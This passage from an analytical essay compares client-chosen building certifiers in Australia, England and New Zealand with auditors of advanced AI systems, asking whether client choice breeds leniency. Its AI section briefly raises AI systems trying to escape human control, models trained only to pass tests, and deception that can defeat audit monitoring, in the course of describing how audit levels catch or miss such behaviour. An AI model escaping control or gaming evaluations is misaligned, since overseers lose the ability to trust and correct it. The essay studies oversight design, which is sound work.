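The Australian Capital Territory promised in 2020 to hire its own certifiers, which would give clients a public alternative, but it is unclear how far this plan has progressed. The territory's *Building and Construction Legislation Amendment Act 2026* instead changes certifiers' duties, including when they must report breaches. Queensland doesn't appear to assign certifiers independently either.

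Western Australia has taken a small step toward random back-checks. For 2025–26, its regulator, Building and Energy, planned at least 30 technical reviews of surveyors' approvals for low- and mid-rise apartment buildings. It would choose about 60% of the surveying firms at random and target the rest. But about 18 randomly selected reviews are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, and reviewers working from documents will miss faults visible only on site.

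NSW chooses which certifiers to audit mostly based on complaints, past discipline and project risk (Building Commission NSW's *How we audit building certifiers*). This is a sensible way to find bad certifiers, but the audit results can't show whether certifiers as a group have become stricter.

### Have new apartments improved?

The best recent figures come from later rounds of the 2021 survey of NSW apartment managers. The share of buildings with serious defects rose from 39% in 2021 to 53% in 2023. Much of the rise probably came from a change in the questions. Insurance News reports that the 2023 survey gave managers a list of what counts as a serious defect, and the 2021 survey did not.

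The overall rate was again 53% in 2025. Building Commission NSW's *2025 Strata Defects Survey* (2026) covers 520 buildings that opened between mid-2018 and mid-2024. It found far fewer defects in the newer ones.

| Type of serious defect | Buildings registered 2018–2021 | Buildings registered 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproofing | 52% | 22% |
| Fire safety | 32% | 16% |
| Roofs, outside walls and other parts of the enclosure | 26% | 15% |
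| Structure | 21% | 10% |
| Key services | 15% | 14% |
| Cladding that breaks the code | 2% | 0% |

Managers reported waterproofing defects in 66% of buildings registered in 2018 and 7% of those registered in 2024. These figures may overstate the improvement because newer buildings have had less time for faults to appear, which Inside Strata's *Building Defects in Strata* calls "detection lag".

By a rough calculation, age could explain about three-quarters of the fall from 52% to 22%. Suppose building quality never changed and buildings began to leak at a steady rate. If 66% leaked within about seven years, about 14% of the buildings that were still dry must have started to leak each year. Buildings from 2022 to 2024 were on average a little over two years old when surveyed, so about 30% of them would have leaked by then, compared with the 22% that the survey found. Age could explain the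 whole fall if leaks usually take a few years to appear.

The figures for key services also support this. The rate of plumbing and electrical defects barely changed, and people probably notice those sooner than a slow leak behind tiles. But structural and fire safety defects both halved, so some real improvement seems likely.

The survey may also overstate how common defects are, as the 2021 survey may have, because only 42% of the managers responded. In 2025, 84% of those who responded said that the reforms had improved how people deal with serious defects, but this could be because builders fix faults faster rather than make fewer. Owners have also become more willing to involve the state. They reported serious defects to the regulator in 36% of affected buildings in 2025, up from 15% in 2021, so a rise in complaints would not mean that buildings were getting worse.

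By 2027 or 2028, buildings from 2022 will be as old as the 2018 buildings were in some of the earlier surveys. Comparing the two groups at the same age, using the same survey questions, would give a much better answer.

### Certifiers or state inspectors?

Even if apartments have improved, it is hard to tell which reform caused the improvement. The new certifier rules and the power to block occupation both took effect in 2020, and the declarations by designers and builders began in 2021. A tower can take several years to build, so work on many buildings registered in 2022 started before the declarations were introduced. State inspections at the end of construction would therefore explain an early improvement better than the new design rules would, but the certifier rules could also have caused it.

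The 2018 certifier rules covered both houses and apartments, while the 2020 powers to inspect buildings and block occupation applied to apartments. If the certifier rules were enough on their own, houses should have improved too.

The limited evidence on houses is discouraging. In slides for a certifiers' conference, the NSW building commissioner, Sherrard (2025), described the state's first audit of every certifier licensed only for houses and similar small buildings. Auditors reviewed records from 728 projects by 427 certifiers, of whom 235 were private and 192 worked for councils. Few of the certifiers knew much about the state's practice standard, although following it is a condition of their registration. Some relied on photographs instead of proper inspection records, and some accepted assumptions about the soil under a house without evidence.

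Sherrard also said that in 90% of new houses the damp-proof course, a waterproof layer in a brick wall, would be found not to reach the wall's outer face. The 90% figure is probably an inspector's estimate, not a measured rate. A fault that common suggests that certifiers and builders shared a bad habit, since it would be odd for nearly every certifier to overlook it as a favor to a client. There are no comparable figures from before 2020, so houses may still have improved since then.

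A separate audit of 38 apartment projects in November 2024 found substandard work by both private and council certifiers. Some had applied the wrong version of the building code, and others had missed required inspections or fire safety problems. The slides don't give a failure rate for either group, so they don't show whether private certifiers did worse.

State inspectors also check much more than certifiers' work. NSW Government's *Building Commission NSW visits 850 sites* describes a statewide campaign in which one set of 20 fines was all for problems with electrical safety switches. Counts of visits and fines show that the NSW regulator is active, which the VBA often was not, but they don't measure how many bad approvals it prevented.

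The New South Wales auditor-general plans to examine in 2026–27 whether agencies are carrying out the 2020 reforms effectively, including those for certifiers (Audit Office of NSW, *Building regulation*). The audit would be more useful if it included random site inspections and reported the results for private and council certifiers separately.

The evidence so far suggests, at most, that a well-funded regulator may have improved apartments while clients still chose their certifiers. If it did, it did so largely by inspecting buildings itself. Those inspections are expensive, and they weaken the original case for private certification, which was that private certifiers would spare the government this work.

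### How insurers responded

Insurers might have disciplined certifiers where regulators did not. A private certifier needs insurance to keep its license, so an insurer could charge lax certifiers more or refuse to cover them.

Insurers acted much more crudely in 2019. They raised premiums sharply, stopped covering claims over combustible cladding or left the market. The Fifth Estate's *News from the front desk issue 444* reports that members of the Insurance Council of Australia had "pretty much abandoned private certifiers". The council's chief executive, Rob Whelan, said the market would return to normal if governments consistently carried out the recommendations of *Building Confidence*.

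Careful certifiers therefore suffered along with careless ones. Insurers may not have been able to tell them apart, since regulators had checked so little of the certifiers' work. Cladding also exposed insurers to many claims at once, because surveyors across the industry had approved the same kinds of panels.

Much construction would have stopped without insured certifiers, so NSW, Victoria and Queensland let certifiers keep working with policies that excluded cladding. This kept building sites open but left less money for owners if a certifier had approved dangerous panels. The threat of losing insurance does little to discipline certifiers if the government can't let them stop working.

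Insurance for homeowners worked poorly too. Victoria's compulsory policies for home building traditionally paid only if the builder had died, disappeared or become insolvent. The insurance system relied on surveyors to check that builders were covered, but the surveyor for the 33 apartments issued the permit even though the builder had insured only 11 of them.

Plumbers in Victoria also carry insurance against defective work. In the cases Weir and Hall reviewed, owners made nine claims against plumbers' insurers, who rejected all but one. Weir and Hall estimate that an owner who has to sue may wait about three years for payment. An insurer that can delay or avoid paying claims has less reason to care whether the work is good.

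Owners often pay for poor work through their insurance. In the 2025 NSW survey, 60% of buildings with serious defects had faced higher premiums. Those premiums can't influence the property developer's choice of certifier, because the developer has usually sold the apartments by then.

#### Ten-year insurance against defects

NSW wants to create a better incentive with latent defects insurance, which covers serious faults in a new apartment building for ten years. The property developer buys the policy, but the owners can claim on it without proving who was careless. Insurers elsewhere usually send their own technical inspectors during construction. These inspectors work for companies that will lose money if the building leaks, so latent defects insurance is closer than certifiers' insurance to what Weil wants for AI.

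New South Wales passed a revised legal framework for defects insurance in 2026, but regulators had not approved any product by mid-August. Bolivar (2026) reports in *NSW defects insurance framework passes* that the insurance firm Ryan Specialty had sought approval since 2023 and did not consider it imminent. Its rival Resilience expected at least one approval soon, but Resilience had sat on the ministerial panel that helped shape the scheme and so had an interest in making the scheme look good.

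The policies will not cover every defect. Under the new definition, a breach of the building code counts if it causes damage or a risk of death or serious injury. Bad workmanship counts if it destroys a building, makes it uninhabitable or puts it at risk of collapse. An insurer might therefore inspect the structure and waterproofing carefully but check less closely for faults that are cheaper to repair.

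Property developers can avoid the insurance by paying the older defects bond instead. NSW has deferred a planned increase in the bond, according to the NSW Government's *Changes in the residential building industry*. The deferral leaves developers with less reason to buy insurance. Those who expect an insurer's inspectors to find problems have the most reason to choose the bond.

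## Would public inspectors do better? Evidence from England

For about 40 years, council inspectors and private certifiers in England have checked the same kinds of building against the same code and competed with each other for clients. England's experience can therefore help show whether leniency comes from private ownership or from competition. Australia's reforms can't separate these two causes, because they kept both private certifiers and client choice.

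### How councils came to compete

Public officials did almost all building control until the Building Act 1984 let clients hire a private certifier instead. According to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), an expert group that advised the government on reform, a private certifier sent the council a notice and took over most of the checking. The council kept the power to enforce the rules and had to take the job back if the certifier could not finish it.

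In 1986 the government approved a single private certifier, the National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes. Other firms could not enter the market until 1997, after the industry objected to NHBC's monopoly on private work. Many clients then moved to private firms, which offered speed and flexibility, while councils struggled to pay for a full service.

If private ownership caused leniency, bad approvals should have become more common once NHBC started work, whereas if competition among many firms caused it, the increase should have come after 1997. There are no back-checks from either period to compare, so we can't use these dates to test either explanation.

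In 2012 and 2013, the government removed several rules that required builders to notify the council at key stages of the work, which gave firms a new way to compete. The panel thinks this made inspections more discretionary and let clients buy fewer or less thorough visits than the job needed.

### What the council missed at Grenfell Tower

A refurbishment finished in 2016 covered Grenfell Tower in combustible insulation and aluminum panels with polyethylene cores. The tower belonged to the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, whose own building control department checked the work. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024) uses emails, site records and the inspectors' testimony to describe in unusual detail how the department failed.

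The architect applied for approval in August 2014, when some site work had already begun. The drawings, which arrived nearly two months later, were incomplete, showed zinc panels instead of the aluminum ones and did not identify the insulation. The inspector, John Hoban, should have rejected the application but did not. He told the Inquiry that he was trying to "work with" the applicant. The department's only fire engineer had advised him that the plans could not be approved with so little information about the smoke ventilation. Hoban said he approved them with conditions, but nobody could find a record of the conditions or any sign that the council had sent its decision.

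According to the Inquiry, Hoban's two most serious errors were failing to recognize that the polyethylene made the panels highly combustible and that the insulation, which he could see on his visits, was unsuitable for such a tall building. He accepted a claim that the insulation had passed a fire test without asking whether the wall in the test matched the one at Grenfell. He also made no site visits between mid-May and mid-August 2015, while contractors were installing the cladding. When he did visit, he missed badly fitted cavity barriers, which are meant to stop fire from spreading behind the panels. The council issued the completion certificate in July 2016.

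Much of this was poor work rather than leniency. Hoban had been an inspector there for more than 25 years but had never handled the recladding of a residential tower, and nobody had trained him for it. The council had cut the department's staff in 2013. Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell ‘reviewing 130 projects’* reports his testimony that he had 130 projects, which would leave about 17 minutes for each in a 37-hour week. His manager's notes show that the manager knew he was struggling to make site visits.

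The Inquiry accepted that Hoban believed the finished building met the rules. But he was too accommodating at the start, when he approved plans he should have rejected. His manager defended this approach by arguing there was little point in rejecting an incomplete application, because the builders could carry on anyway. The Inquiry found this disturbing because it let the industry's habits override the law.

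#### Did competition affect the council?

The panel quotes the Inquiry's broader conclusion that commercial interests had helped turn building control into a source of advice for the industry. On this view, private certifiers had a reason to keep their clients happy, and competing with them gave councils a similar conflict of interest.

But the Inquiry's chapter on the Kensington inspectors does not list competition as a cause, and it contains no evidence that Hoban feared losing the job to a private firm. The architect asked the department about its fee in 2012, but any client would do that. Competition may have shaped how council inspectors thought about applicants without affecting any particular decision. Researchers could test this by checking whether councils with few private rivals rejected more incomplete applications.

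Kensington was also checking work on its own building, a conflict of interest unrelated to competition. The panel warns that when a council runs a large project, the rest of the council may ignore a weak building control department. Giving all inspections back to councils would make this problem more common.

The private building surveyor at the Lacrosse tower in Melbourne also approved panels with polyethylene cores, so a public and a private inspector made much the same mistake. Better training and a clearer code might have helped both of them more than working in the other sector would have.

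### When manufacturers pay for certificates

Building inspectors can't test every product themselves, so they often rely on certificates. A manufacturer chooses and pays a certification body to assess a product, then shows the certificate to architects and inspectors. So even inspectors who work for a council and have no client to please often depend on an assessment the manufacturer paid for.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body, certified the aluminum panels used at Grenfell. It also certified K15, an insulation product made by Kingspan that contractors used in parts of the tower. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the BBA issued the first K15 certificate in 2008 without assessing the product's manufacture, testing or performance in fire. In that certificate, the BBA gave K15 a fire rating for which no test data existed. It also told designers to consult Kingspan before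 using K15 on buildings over 18 meters tall, which in effect let the manufacturer approve its own product. A revised certificate in 2013 wrongly stated that K15 met the official guidance for tall buildings.

The Inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers deceived the BBA, but also found an "ingrained willingness to cultivate customers" at the BBA. The BBA let Kingspan supply the wording about fire and did not check it. It also had the right to demand information from the maker of the aluminum panels, but did not insist when the company ignored its requests.

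The most useful comparison is with LABC, which represents councils' building control departments and also sold certificates to manufacturers. It certified both K15 and the main insulation product at Grenfell, Celotex RS5000, using misleading wording that the manufacturers had suggested. Several organizations and individuals warned LABC about its K15 certificates, but it effectively ignored the warnings. The Inquiry concluded that LABC was willing to accommodate its customers at the expense of the people who relied on its certificates.

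LABC's ties to the public sector did not make it stricter than the BBA when manufacturers were its customers. This is some of the best evidence from England that the client relationship matters more than who owns the inspector. But it covers only a few products, which the Inquiry examined because of their connection to a disaster. The Inquiry did not look at LABC's other certificates, though it doubted that the two it examined were exceptions.

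Accreditation did not solve the problem either. The national accreditation body, UKAS, had assessed the BBA for many years. The Inquiry found that UKAS relied too much on the honesty of the organizations it assessed and did not always follow up the failings it identified. UKAS's strongest sanction was to suspend or withdraw accreditation.

#### NHBC had money at stake

NHBC played no direct part in the Grenfell refurbishment, but it was the building control body for a large share of new housing. The Inquiry found that NHBC repeatedly accommodated Kingspan for commercial reasons and was unwilling to upset its customers and the wider industry by revealing how many tall buildings had combustible insulation in their walls. The Inquiry saw an "irreconcilable tension" between regulation and commercial pressure.

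This matters for the idea that insurers make good inspectors, because NHBC sells long warranties on many of the homes it inspects and can lose money if it misses a fault. The panel thinks combining inspections and warranties should, in principle, encourage builders to get the work right the first time. But the warranties did not lead NHBC to speak up about the insulation.

There are two likely reasons. Dangerous insulation costs a warranty provider nothing until there is a fire or someone discovers the fault. And once NHBC had accepted the insulation on many buildings, admitting the mistake could have led to claims on all of them at once. A financial stake may therefore make an inspector more careful before approving a building but less willing to admit a mistake afterward.

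| Body | Ownership | Who chose it | Who paid it | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kensington's building control department | Public | Applicant, who could have used a private certifier | Applicant | Approved cladding without basic information about it |
| NHBC | Private | Builder | Builder | Accommodated Kingspan and stayed quiet about combustible insulation |
| BBA | Private | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Certified fire performance it had not checked |
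| LABC | Represents public departments | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Used manufacturers' misleading wording and ignored warnings |

### Ending client choice for tall buildings

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended clients' choice of inspector for "higher-risk" buildings. These are mainly residential buildings that have at least seven stories or are at least 18 meters tall. Since October 2023, a new public body, the Building Safety Regulator, has been the only building control authority for them. Developers need its approval before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. The act also requires every building inspector in England, public or private, to register. Clients can still choose between councils and private certifiers for most other work.

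The regulator soon fell far behind. It is supposed to decide on plans for a new tower within 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions often took around nine months. A property developer with £20 million tied up in land and design work, borrowed at 8% interest, would pay about £830,000 more in interest by waiting nine months instead of 12 weeks. The delays can also harm safety, because the regulator has to approve the replacement of dangerous cladding on existing towers, and residents live with the risk while they wait.

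Some of the delay arose because the regulator, unlike Kensington, sent back many applications that did not show how the building would meet the rules. But it also had too few specialists and was slow to bring them together. Competition does help with speed, because a firm whose frustrated clients can go elsewhere has more reason than a monopoly to fix such problems quickly.

The government has since moved the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive to a new body, as BCLP's *Key takeaways from the third Grenfell progress report* (2026) explains. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government stressed the need to avoid "undue delays" while keeping robust oversight of safety-critical work.

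It is too early to say whether towers have become safer. Few have gone through the new system from start to finish, and a high rejection rate could mean strict inspectors, poor applications or unclear instructions.

The regulator also has a conflict of interest, because it approves tall buildings and oversees building control across England. The panel heard that the pressure of approving tall buildings was leaving less capacity for oversight. The panel suggests that the government consider giving the approvals to a separate national body. A public inspector needs someone to check its work as much as a private one does, and the regulator is poorly placed to judge its own decisions.

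### Pressure on both councils and private firms

The Inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether people with a commercial interest should carry out building control. The government appointed five people, led by the engineer Judith Hackitt. She had led the main official review of building safety after the fire, which recommended ending client choice for high-risk residential buildings. The panel therefore did not come to the question completely fresh.

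The Building Control Independent Panel met monthly from April 2025 to March 2026, took written evidence and visited inspectors around England. In its May 2026 report, the panel describes a market of nearly 250 council departments and around 80 private firms. It concludes that clients put commercial pressure on both groups to inspect less rigorously and to avoid enforcement. The panel thinks that how often an inspector visits an ordinary building may depend more on the client than on the risk.

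The panel heard testimony about houses and extensions that inspectors visited only at the end, after the builders had covered up structural defects, and about small commercial projects with no meaningful oversight. It did not recheck a sample of buildings, so it can't say how common these problems are or whether private firms are worse than councils.

#### Low fees

Private firms can set their own prices, and the panel found that some charge too little to pay for proper oversight. Suppose an extension needs six visits that cost £100 each. A firm that plans to make only two visits can charge £300 and still make a profit, while a careful firm loses money at any price below £600. The careful firm then either loses the job or cuts its visits, even if neither firm ever knowingly passes a fault.

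This comes closer to a race to the bottom than anything in the Australian evidence, because the panel describes careful firms being at a commercial disadvantage. But the panel did not track prices, visits or missed faults over time, so it can't show that standards kept falling. It also heard that some firms use profits from warranties to sell building control cheaply.

Rules from 2010 limit which costs councils can recover through fees, and councils often spend the income from building control on other services. Higher fees would therefore not guarantee more inspectors. The panel wants the government to let councils recover their full costs and to reserve the income for building control.

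It also asks the government to consider a minimum number of inspections for common types of building, with fees that cover them. This would stop firms from competing by skipping visits while leaving clients free to choose, though an inspector could still overlook a fault during a visit.

#### Delayed enforcement

A private certifier in England has an unusually strong reason to avoid formal action. Only councils can issue compliance and stop notices, which order a builder to fix a fault or stop work. A private certifier who wants one issued must hand the whole job back to the council, a step known as a reversion. Under the earlier condition for when honesty is profitable, an adverse finding that needs formal action therefore makes losing the job certain rather than just a risk.

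The panel heard that some private certifiers delay this step to protect their commercial relationships. The council then takes over a half-finished project with little warning, perhaps after the builders have covered the worst faults. Councils also take over work when private firms close, as the Assent Group did. The panel links these closures partly to firms charging too little.

It recommends letting private certifiers issue compliance and stop notices themselves. A certifier could then act against a builder without giving up the job. The change is sensible and does not depend on the bigger reforms.

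Public inspectors are not reliably strict either. Councils have full enforcement powers, but the panel found they rarely use them, even with evidence that a builder broke the rules. They lack lawyers and money, and many are reluctant to risk losing in court. The Victorian Building Authority in Australia, which had no clients to please, also rarely used its powers.

### Independent assignment with private inspectors

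The panel says that nobody designing the system from scratch would let clients choose their own regulator. It wants to end client choice but keep private certifiers.

A small number of new public organizations, called Building Control Bodies, would take over councils' legal duties. Each would be independent of the councils and cover a larger area than a council does. It would handle every project in its area, including the councils' own, which would help with the conflict of interest that Kensington had at Grenfell. The body would check the plans and then assign inspections to a council team or a private firm, based on competence, capacity and the project's risk. Eventually it would also issue completion certificates. A planned national regulator for the construction industry would oversee these bodies.

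The panel considered letting the new bodies do inspections themselves but prefers that they don't. A body with its own inspectors might give them the best jobs and would have to judge their work against that of outside firms.

The plan would change who chooses the inspector and how the price is set, but clients would still pay. The panel suggests exploring set fees, which clients would pay through a shared online system. Inspectors could then no longer win work by charging less, and the fee could cover all the visits a job needs.

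The pollution trial in Gujarat combined assignment with surprise back-checks, but none of the panel's 21 recommendations calls for random repeat inspections. The panel does want the regulator to replace its current performance measures with 20 or fewer, covering matters such as whether inspectors make enough visits. But inspectors could make every required visit and still miss faults, and these measures might not reveal that.

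#### Why clients keep a preference for now

During a transition period, clients could name the inspector they prefer, but the new body would make the final decision. The panel gives practical reasons for this. Ending clients' choice of inspector needs new laws, political agreement and enough staff. A sudden change could disrupt inspectors who do good work while the government is trying to get 1.5 million homes built. The panel also cites the new regulator's difficult start as a reason to go slowly.

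The benefit of this halfway step depends on how often the body overrules clients. Suppose a private certifier that makes a strict decision has a 50% chance of losing the client when clients can choose freely. If the body accepts clients' preferences 90% of the time, that chance falls only to about 45%. If it accepts them 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 10%. A body that is busy and has little information about inspectors would probably accept most preferences, and the transition could then last for years without changing much.

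The shortage of inspectors is a good reason to be cautious about banning private certifiers. The panel reports that England is about 2,000 inspectors short and that another 1,500 are expected to retire by 2035. Councils also lose newly trained inspectors to private firms that pay more. A ban would not create any new inspectors, and some private inspectors might leave the profession instead of joining a council. The panel also heard that the new registration system relies too heavily on exams and could drive out experienced inspectors.

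### The government has not agreed to end client choice

The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), published on the same day as the panel's findings, accepts the panel's diagnosis and promises more analysis and, where needed, consultation. The government accepted all five of the panel's principles, including that regulatory decisions "must be insulated from commercial incentives", according to details reprinted in *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026) by Socotec, a private building control firm. The government did not commit to assigning inspectors independently, though it is hard to see how it could fully apply that principle while clients choose their inspectors. Ministers in New South Wales also criticized client choice and then kept it.

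The government has been more willing to spend money on staff. It will invest £55 million in building control over three years and expects this to pay for recruiting and training up to 700 new inspectors. The UK government's *£70m funding to address building safety professional shortages* presents this as a response to a House of Lords committee that had asked for more capacity. Even if all 700 stay, they would fill only about a third of the current gap. The funding comes to less than £80,000 per new inspector, so councils will need fee income to keep paying them afterward. The government plans to let councils recover more of their costs.

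It will also spend £5 million of this money in a few areas that are building many homes but have too few inspectors. These "pathfinder" areas will test new ways for building control teams to work together. According to Tresham, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, the government is still considering how building control should fit with the planned construction regulator.

LABC (2026) welcomed the panel's report as a significant contribution and praised it for recognising inspectors' skill. In its statement, LABC took no position on ending client choice, which would affect the councils it represents as well as private firms.

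A body that assigns work by competence may first need better records. The panel found that the data on inspections and enforcement are too incomplete for the regulator to judge how well inspectors are doing, so such a body would have little basis for its decisions. Planning Portal's *Building control at a turning point* (2026) likewise argues that a regulator has to be able to see what is happening in order to manage it. Planning Portal runs an online application service, so it has an interest in digital reform, but the point is correct.

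### New Zealand returned the work to councils

New Zealand let private certifiers compete with councils under its Building Act 1991. Over the next decade or so, builders put up thousands of homes that let in water and trapped it in the walls, where it rotted the timber frames. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

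Both private certifiers and councils approved leaky homes. In 2010 the country's Supreme Court confirmed that councils owed homeowners a duty of care when inspecting apartments, in a case about buildings that a council had approved. Councils paid for many repairs because they were often the only party left that could pay. Insurers had stopped covering private certifiers for leaks, and many of those firms closed. The payments therefore don't show that councils were worse inspectors.

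The Building Act 2004 returned nearly all of this work to councils. Newer homes leak less, but the government also tightened the rules on treating timber and keeping water out of walls around the same time. A council inspector in the 1990s could approve untreated timber and risky cladding because the rules and common practice allowed them. New Zealand's experience is therefore good evidence that council inspectors can miss the same faults as private certifiers, but it can't show whether removing the private certifiers helped.

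### What public inspection fixes, and how to find out more

A public inspector with a local monopoly doesn't have to please a client to get the next job, and it can't lose work to a cheaper rival that makes fewer visits. The Building Safety Regulator has both advantages, but the Kensington department had neither, because its clients could have gone to a private certifier.

Making inspectors public doesn't by itself give them enough time, training or willingness to enforce the rules. It also creates a conflict of interest when the same authority owns the building, and a monopoly has less reason to work quickly. The evidence from England is therefore stronger for taking the choice of inspector away from clients than for getting rid of private firms. But most of that evidence comes from testimony and one disaster, and nobody has measured how many faults each kind of inspector misses.

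England already has two sources of data that could help. When a private firm closes, councils take over its unfinished jobs. An independent team could inspect a random sample of those jobs and a random sample of the council's own unfinished work, although a firm close to collapse may have been inspecting less carefully than usual. Researchers could also follow inspectors who leave a council for a private firm and see whether they start to miss more faults than colleagues of similar experience who stay.

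A trial in the pathfinder areas would give a clearer answer. It would use a fixed fee and back-checks, like the trial proposed earlier for separating choice from payment, but it would have three groups: clients who choose their inspector, clients assigned by lottery to a council inspector, and clients assigned by lottery to a private certifier.

If each inspector did ten of the rechecked jobs and results from the same inspector tended to be slightly alike, researchers would need to recheck about 410 jobs in each group, instead of 280, to detect the same difference as in that trial. At £500 per recheck, covering all three groups would cost about £615,000, or 12% of the pathfinder budget.

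The lottery would have to cover most of the work in an area, because otherwise a private certifier might still go easy on an assigned client to win that client's other projects. If, under such a lottery, assigned private certifiers missed about as many faults as assigned council inspectors, and inspectors chosen by clients missed more than either, the problem would be client choice, not private ownership.

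## Does the building evidence carry over to AI?

Building certifiers and AI auditors both work for clients who would like an easy pass, but differences between the two markets could make AI auditors more or less lenient than building certifiers. AI assurance also has a short track record, which can help test the comparison.

### How the two markets differ

There are only a few leading AI developers, and they are very large. A certifier who loses one builder can find another, but an auditor that loses one of six developers may lose a third or half of its income. This makes the auditor more likely to be lenient. The accounting firms that Reynolds and Francis studied were not more lenient with their biggest clients, but those firms had many other clients. On the other hand, reporters would notice if a famous AI company dropped its auditor after a bad report, whereas hardly anyone follows which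 certifier a builder uses.

AI also has no settled safety code. After the Lacrosse fire, a tribunal could rule that the surveyor was wrong because the building code limited each film of glue to 1 millimeter. AI safety has few rules that specific. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit evaluator, but was writing personally. Without a code, it is harder to catch a lenient auditor, and even an honest one may pass a dangerous model.

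AI failures may be hard to trace to an audit. A leak can be traced to a particular wall, but a hacker may use several AI models, and the developer may have replaced the audited model by the time anyone investigates. This makes lenient auditors less likely to be exposed, and so makes leniency more likely. But back-checks could be easier in AI than in building if developers had to keep an exact copy of each audited model and its settings. A second auditor could then rerun the tests years later, whereas a building inspector would have to break open the walls.

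Harm to outsiders is a problem in both markets. Neither a later buyer of a leaky apartment nor the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack had a say in who certified the building or the AI system. The AI market may handle ordinary faults better than the building market does, because a business that buys an AI system usually deals with the developer again and can switch to another.

Access is probably the biggest difference between buildings and AI. A certifier who can't get into a building can refuse to approve it, and the owner may then be unable to use it. An AI evaluator with no legal right of access sees only what the developer chooses to show, and the developer can release the model anyway. Better technology solves part of the problem. MINT Research describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, in which Google could not see the evaluator's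 test prompts. Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test, but a developer can still refuse to take part.

Finally, AI systems change within months, while most of a building stays the same for decades. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, for example if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. It is unclear whether the need for more frequent audits would make auditors more lenient, because a developer would have more chances to replace a strict auditor, but a new auditor would also have more chances to find what the last one missed.

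| Feature | Building | Advanced AI | Effect on leniency in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Many, mostly small | A few very large ones | More likely |
| Standard | Detailed code | No settled code | More likely |
| Tracing failures | Slow, but the building remains | Often difficult, unless developers keep copies | More likely for now |
| Harm to outsiders | Later buyers, tenants and neighbors | Anyone, for the worst risks | Similar, or less likely for ordinary faults |
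| Access | Certifier can withhold approval | Developer mostly decides | More likely |
| Change | Slow | Within months | Unclear |

Low fees are probably a smaller problem in AI than in English building control. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a fairly thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, which is little for any developer large enough to fall under the Illinois law. But if a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, delaying it by a month would cost about $170 million. A developer therefore has a much stronger reason to look for an auditor that rarely delays releases than to look for a cheap one.

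An AI auditor hired by a leading developer seems likely to face more pressure than a typical building certifier. The building evidence may therefore understate the danger for AI, although it does not show how much leniency resulted from letting clients choose their certifiers.

### Making audits comparable

Customers can reward strict auditors only if they can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. Each level sets out how long an audit lasts, what the auditor sees and which problems the audit could still miss.

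| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
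| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The levels address a problem that building certifiers rarely have. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, some only inside the company. An auditor can correctly conclude that the best-known product is safe and never see a riskier internal version. Or the auditor may test a model with its safety filters on, although some customers use it without them. Many such mistakes are possible at the first level, but by the third the auditor can examine everything the company does.

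The rules on independence also get stricter with each level. At the first level, auditors must only disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they need several sources of income and must wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At the third, someone other than the audited company must pay, and an oversight body can inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept client payment for the audits they consider feasible now, but not for those they would trust most.

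A standard label would make it harder to sell three weeks of testing as a full audit. But the levels mostly measure access and effort, and an auditor with months of access can still be lenient about what it finds. Auditors could also exaggerate their level if nobody checked. If customers started to demand the second level, auditors might race to the bottom by offering that label for less and less work.

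### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has one of the longest records of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain AI tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, and white applicants are the most-selected group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75.

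The law sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor can't fail a tool. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that dislikes its numbers can therefore decide that its tool isn't covered, which is easier than finding a lenient auditor.

Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search 391 employers' websites. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or had decided that it didn't apply to them, hence the title. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on 16 interviews led by Lara Groves, found that auditors struggled to get data and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate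 auditor.

The state comptroller's auditors later reviewed how the city enforced the law. They reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that might have broken the law. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

This was in effect a back-check of the regulator, which did badly. Like the Victorian Building Authority, it relied on complaints from people who had little chance of spotting a violation. But the state auditors checked whether companies followed the law, so the result doesn't show whether the bias auditors were lenient. New York's experience is better evidence that weak enforcement can leave auditors with little work than it is evidence that auditors compete on leniency.

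### What people in the industry expect

For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know the field well. The interviewees saw regulation as an important source of demand and thought market forces could help too. They broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk, but they disagreed about how to apply these skills in practice and who should accredit auditors. Some worried that technical standards would limit what an audit covers.

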